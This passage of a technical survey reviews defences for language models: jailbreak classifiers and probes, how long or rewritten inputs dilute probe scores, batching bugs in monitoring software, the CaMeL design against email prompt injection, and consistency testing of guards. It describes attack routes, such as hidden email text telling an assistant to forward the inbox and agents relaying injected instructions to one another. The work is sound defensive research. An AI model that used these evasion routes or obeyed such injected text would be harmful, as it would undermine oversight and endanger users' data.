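| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the differences in robustness are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. Even if the latest system were no better than the first, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, in which testers found 8 vulnerabilities, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. These calculations treat all attempts as alike, although the guarded models and some of the questions and payments changed between tests.

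The newest system has a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.38% in 2025, but a retuned version of the older design had already reached 0.073%. In the earlier tests of the cascade, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Probes also helped because their mistakes differed from those of classifiers. On past jailbreak attempts, the probe and a separate classifier gave less similar scores than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This agrees with Yang's finding that a second check adds more protection when it works differently from the first.

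### Probes trained on short inputs

A probe combines its scores for many tokens into one verdict, and on long inputs the result depends heavily on how it combines them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

Suppose a probe gives each of ten consecutive harmful tokens a score of 20 and every harmless token a score of −1, and flags a text if the average is above zero. With 90 harmless tokens, the average is 1.1 and the probe flags the text. With 9,990, the average falls to −0.98 and the probe misses it. Chen and colleagues found the same dilution in guard models. A probe that instead averages each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result would score the text 20 in both cases.

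Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on shorter material. They then tested the probes on short attacks of under 10,000 tokens and on long attacks made by adding computer code. Some of the long attacks were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

| How the classifier reaches a verdict | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs |
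|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 highest token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate guard | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The two averaging probes would have seemed adequate in a test of short inputs, but they missed nearly every long attack. Taking the highest scores fixes this but can cause false alarms, because a long text gives a probe more chances to produce a high score by accident. The version that missed no long attacks flagged 82.1% of ordinary long inputs.

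Training on long inputs worked too, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Changing how the probe combines its scores worked nearly as well without that expense. LongGuard's chunked detection is similar in that it judges pieces of the text separately, but the guard must process the text again, whereas the probe reuses the main model's computations.

Kramár and colleagues also tried sending uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they sent on about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google used these findings when it added probes to Gemini's public products.

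The ten-token probe fixed the problem with input length but still missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns and 42.5% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### One shared path for internal checks

The software around a probe can also make it fail. A server processes many users' requests in one batch and changes their positions as some finish and others arrive. If the software keeps a probe's reading with a position in the batch instead of with the request it came from, it may refuse one user because of another user's harmful question and let the harmful answer through.

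Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, built software that handles this once for every kind of internal check. They modelled it on a part of the Linux operating system that lets different security programs share the same control points. Their software, called LMSM for short, has three duties:

- keep each reading with the request that produced it;
- record whether every check that the operator requires has run;
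- hold back the answer until those checks are complete.

If a required check returns no reading, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, a check that silently failed to run would leave its input channel as unprotected as one with no check.

In 37,488 test runs, no reading or decision reached the wrong request. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues then removed the parts that kept each reading with its request, but left the probe and its rules unchanged. In one run of 1,704 requests, the system released 878 answers it had previously refused. Testing the probe offline would not have revealed this problem.

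They also measured how well a set of probes stopped harmful answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The attack success rate on the public test HarmBench fell from 39.4% to 3.3%, while refusals of the harmless requests in XSTest rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The server kept at least 96% of its normal speed.

| | Harmful answers released | Needless refusals | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, reading finished answers | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
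| Probes in LMSM | 1.7% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.5% | 3.3% | 10.2% |

The probes' rate is 1.7% here because this comparison used a different judge. A third, stricter judge rated 8.4% of the answers harmful with the probes and 50.1% without them. The large reduction therefore doesn't depend on a single judge, but the estimate of the remaining risk varies by judge.

The probes in these tests checked each answer only once, after its first 64 tokens, so they could not catch harm that appeared later. Checking after every token covers the whole answer but raised needless refusals to 5.2%. The system also withholds the answer until the model has finished writing, which users would notice as a delay. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues tested only single-turn requests and did not test attackers who adapted to the probes. A shared path makes it easier to apply the same check to every kind of input, but each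 kind still needs its own test.

### Limiting what an email can cause

A good check may still let too many attacks through. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic uses classifiers to scan all untrusted content that enters the model's context. With improved safeguards, an adaptive attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 8.0% to 1.4%. Anthropic said that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

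CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does not depend on recognising an attack. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
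2. Ordinary software runs the program. A separate reading model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. The software tags the address as coming from the email. Tags record where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the tags. If Bob's address is one the user already trusts, the software sends the message. Otherwise it asks the user.

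If an attacker hides text in the email telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox, the planning model never receives that text, so the program contains no step that forwards anything. The text could still make the reading model return a stranger's address, so the policy in step 4 is still needed. In 2023, Willison proposed a two-model design without the tags, which could have sent the message to the stranger.

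CaMeL protects the choice of actions better than the content of answers. If the user asks only for a summary of an email, hidden text in the email may still distort the summary. The design also assumes that the user is trustworthy, so it does not address jailbreaks.

### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in its original tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests by other researchers confirmed the security results but found that CaMeL reduced usefulness more than in the original tests.

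In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tasks among several agents and tested five models. CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this benchmark cannot show whether CaMeL would help it against stronger attacks.

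On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This is partly because the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output without seeing it. Better planning models do this more successfully, so the loss may continue to shrink.

Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off the policies in step 4, which can reduce the number of tasks completed by far more. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking tasks with its policies on. That paper's own system completed roughly twice as many, about the same as CaMeL without policies. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens on AgentDojo, compared with 2.60 million and 2.37 million for two other defences that control an agent from outside the model.

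*The Same Zero* (2026) tested a cruder limit, a filter that restricts which tools an agent may use. No attack succeeded with the filter on, but the agent completed 25.0% of its tasks, down from 86.6%. Without any defence, only 4.3% of attacks had succeeded, so the filter removed a fairly small risk but also most of the agent's usefulness.

CaMeL was also designed for one agent at a time. In the tests with several agents, one agent could copy text from a website into its message to another, which then treated the text as an instruction from its user. Every attack that still succeeded worked this way. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and outside data through separate channels, no attack succeeded, but usefulness fell by another 3.2 points on average.

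Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case because the planning model cannot see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for many possible screens. The average program had about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models. Misleading content on a page remained a threat because it could influence which branch the agent followed, although it could not add a step to the program.

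People have to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date, and they may approve requests without thinking if the software asks too often. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to require, for example, that an agent close every incident ticket before finishing. They add a check of the whole program before it runs, which can also stop the agent from spending time and money on a faulty plan.

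These losses suggest using strict separation where a wrong action would be harmful and the steps are predictable, as in paying invoices. Strict separation suits open-ended work less well, and it cannot handle a request such as "do whatever this email asks", where the untrusted text must determine the actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes researchers who accept this trade-off and deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

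### One case in many forms

A developer also needs to know whether a repair has removed the weakest path or only lowered the average success rate of attacks. Consistency testing checks this by presenting the same case in many forms and comparing the results. It adapts metamorphic testing, a method for checking software when nobody knows the right answer for every input. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of *x*, but the program must give the same result for *x* and π − *x*.

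To test a safeguard, a tester might present one harmful request as a short message, a passage in a long document, a translation, a recording and a tool's output. The safeguard should give the same verdict each time. The tester should also present a harmless request on the same subject in each of these forms, to expose a safeguard that blocks every recording, for example. LinguaGuardBench applied this method across languages, and UniGuard's training examples put one case into several formats.

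If *m*₁ to *m*ₖ are the shares of harmful cases missed in each of *k* forms, the tester should report the worst value, max(*m*), and the spread, max(*m*) − min(*m*), as well as the average. The following figures from Kramár and colleagues show why. They combine miss rates for short attacks, long attacks, multi-turn attacks, known jailbreaks and rewritten requests, weighted equally.

| Attacks missed | Average | Worst | Spread (points) |
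|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as guard | 11.5% | 20.7% | 14.6 |
| Ten-token probe | 16.5% | 42.5% | 40.1 |
| Probe designed by an automated search | 17.1% | 32.1% | 27.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as guard | 19.0% | 33.9% | 23.2 |

The ten-token probe has the second-best average, but its weakest path is the worst of all the systems compared. A developer who looked only at the average would choose it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though an attacker who knew each system's weakest path would have more success against the probe. This is only an approximate test of consistency, because the long and multi-turn attacks contained different requests from the others.

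Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) tested classifiers that detect bad practice in software projects. When the researchers rewrote the workflow files without changing the right answers, one model's accuracy rose only from 70.68% to 71.26%, yet 54 of its labels changed; 30 became correct and 24 became incorrect. Chance was an unlikely cause, because that model had given identical labels when the researchers repeated the original test. Another model changed about 30 labels on repetition alone, so testers need to measure this variation before they attribute changes to the rewriting.

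The worst result should be read with care because it is partly luck. Suppose a guard misses 10% of cases in each of 20 forms, and the tester tries 50 cases per form. The worst form will typically show a miss rate of about 18%, even though the guard handles all the forms equally well. Retesting that form on new cases would correct this.

A rewritten case must also keep its meaning. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, advises caution with conversions that are supposed to preserve meaning. People should therefore check at least a sample of the rewritten cases, especially those where the verdict changed.

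*BanglaShield* (2026) tested prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a mixture of Bangla and English. Two guards built for safety reduced models' average compliance with harmful requests to between 16.5% and 22.6%, but they also blocked up to 63% of offensive but harmless prompts that deserved an answer.

### The objection that no list is complete

A consistency test covers only the forms of input on its list, and an attacker can use one that isn't listed. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), which applied the method to computer code, therefore limits its conclusions to the changes it tested. The impossibility results for filters are a more general reason to expect that some gap will always remain.

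The objection is right that a good result cannot show that a system is safe. Apart from sampling error, the rate for the true weakest path is at least as bad as the worst rate on the list, and it may be worse. But a bad result can show that a system is unsafe even if the list is incomplete. The averaging probes missed at least about nine in ten long attacks, so a developer can tell that they need repair without testing any other form.

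Testers also have to decide which forms to include. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026), a study of programs that look for security flaws in code, used only changes that could plausibly occur in routine maintenance, since testers learn little about practice from arbitrary ones. This restriction makes sense for studying accidental failures, but attackers have no reason to keep to plausible forms. A test of safeguards therefore needs both plausible and implausible forms. It also needs to report their results separately, because a failure on ordinary Swahili affects many honest users, while a failure on an odd encoding mostly helps attackers.

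Some forms of input should be kept out of training and used only for testing. If a guard does much better on the forms it trained on than on the others, it has probably learned to recognize only those forms. Mishra and colleagues' stateful guard had this problem with new families of attack. The size of the gap gives a rough idea of how the guard might do on an unforeseen form, provided that the forms left out are really different from the rest. New incidents can supply more test forms, but each one stops being a fair test once the developer has trained on it.

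Combinations make the list much longer, but testers don't have to try them all. In the earlier example, 80 well-chosen combinations out of the 960 can include every pair, such as Welsh with a photograph or a long text with a tool's output. These tests would reveal a weakness that depends on two of the differences, but could miss one that appears only when three or more occur together.
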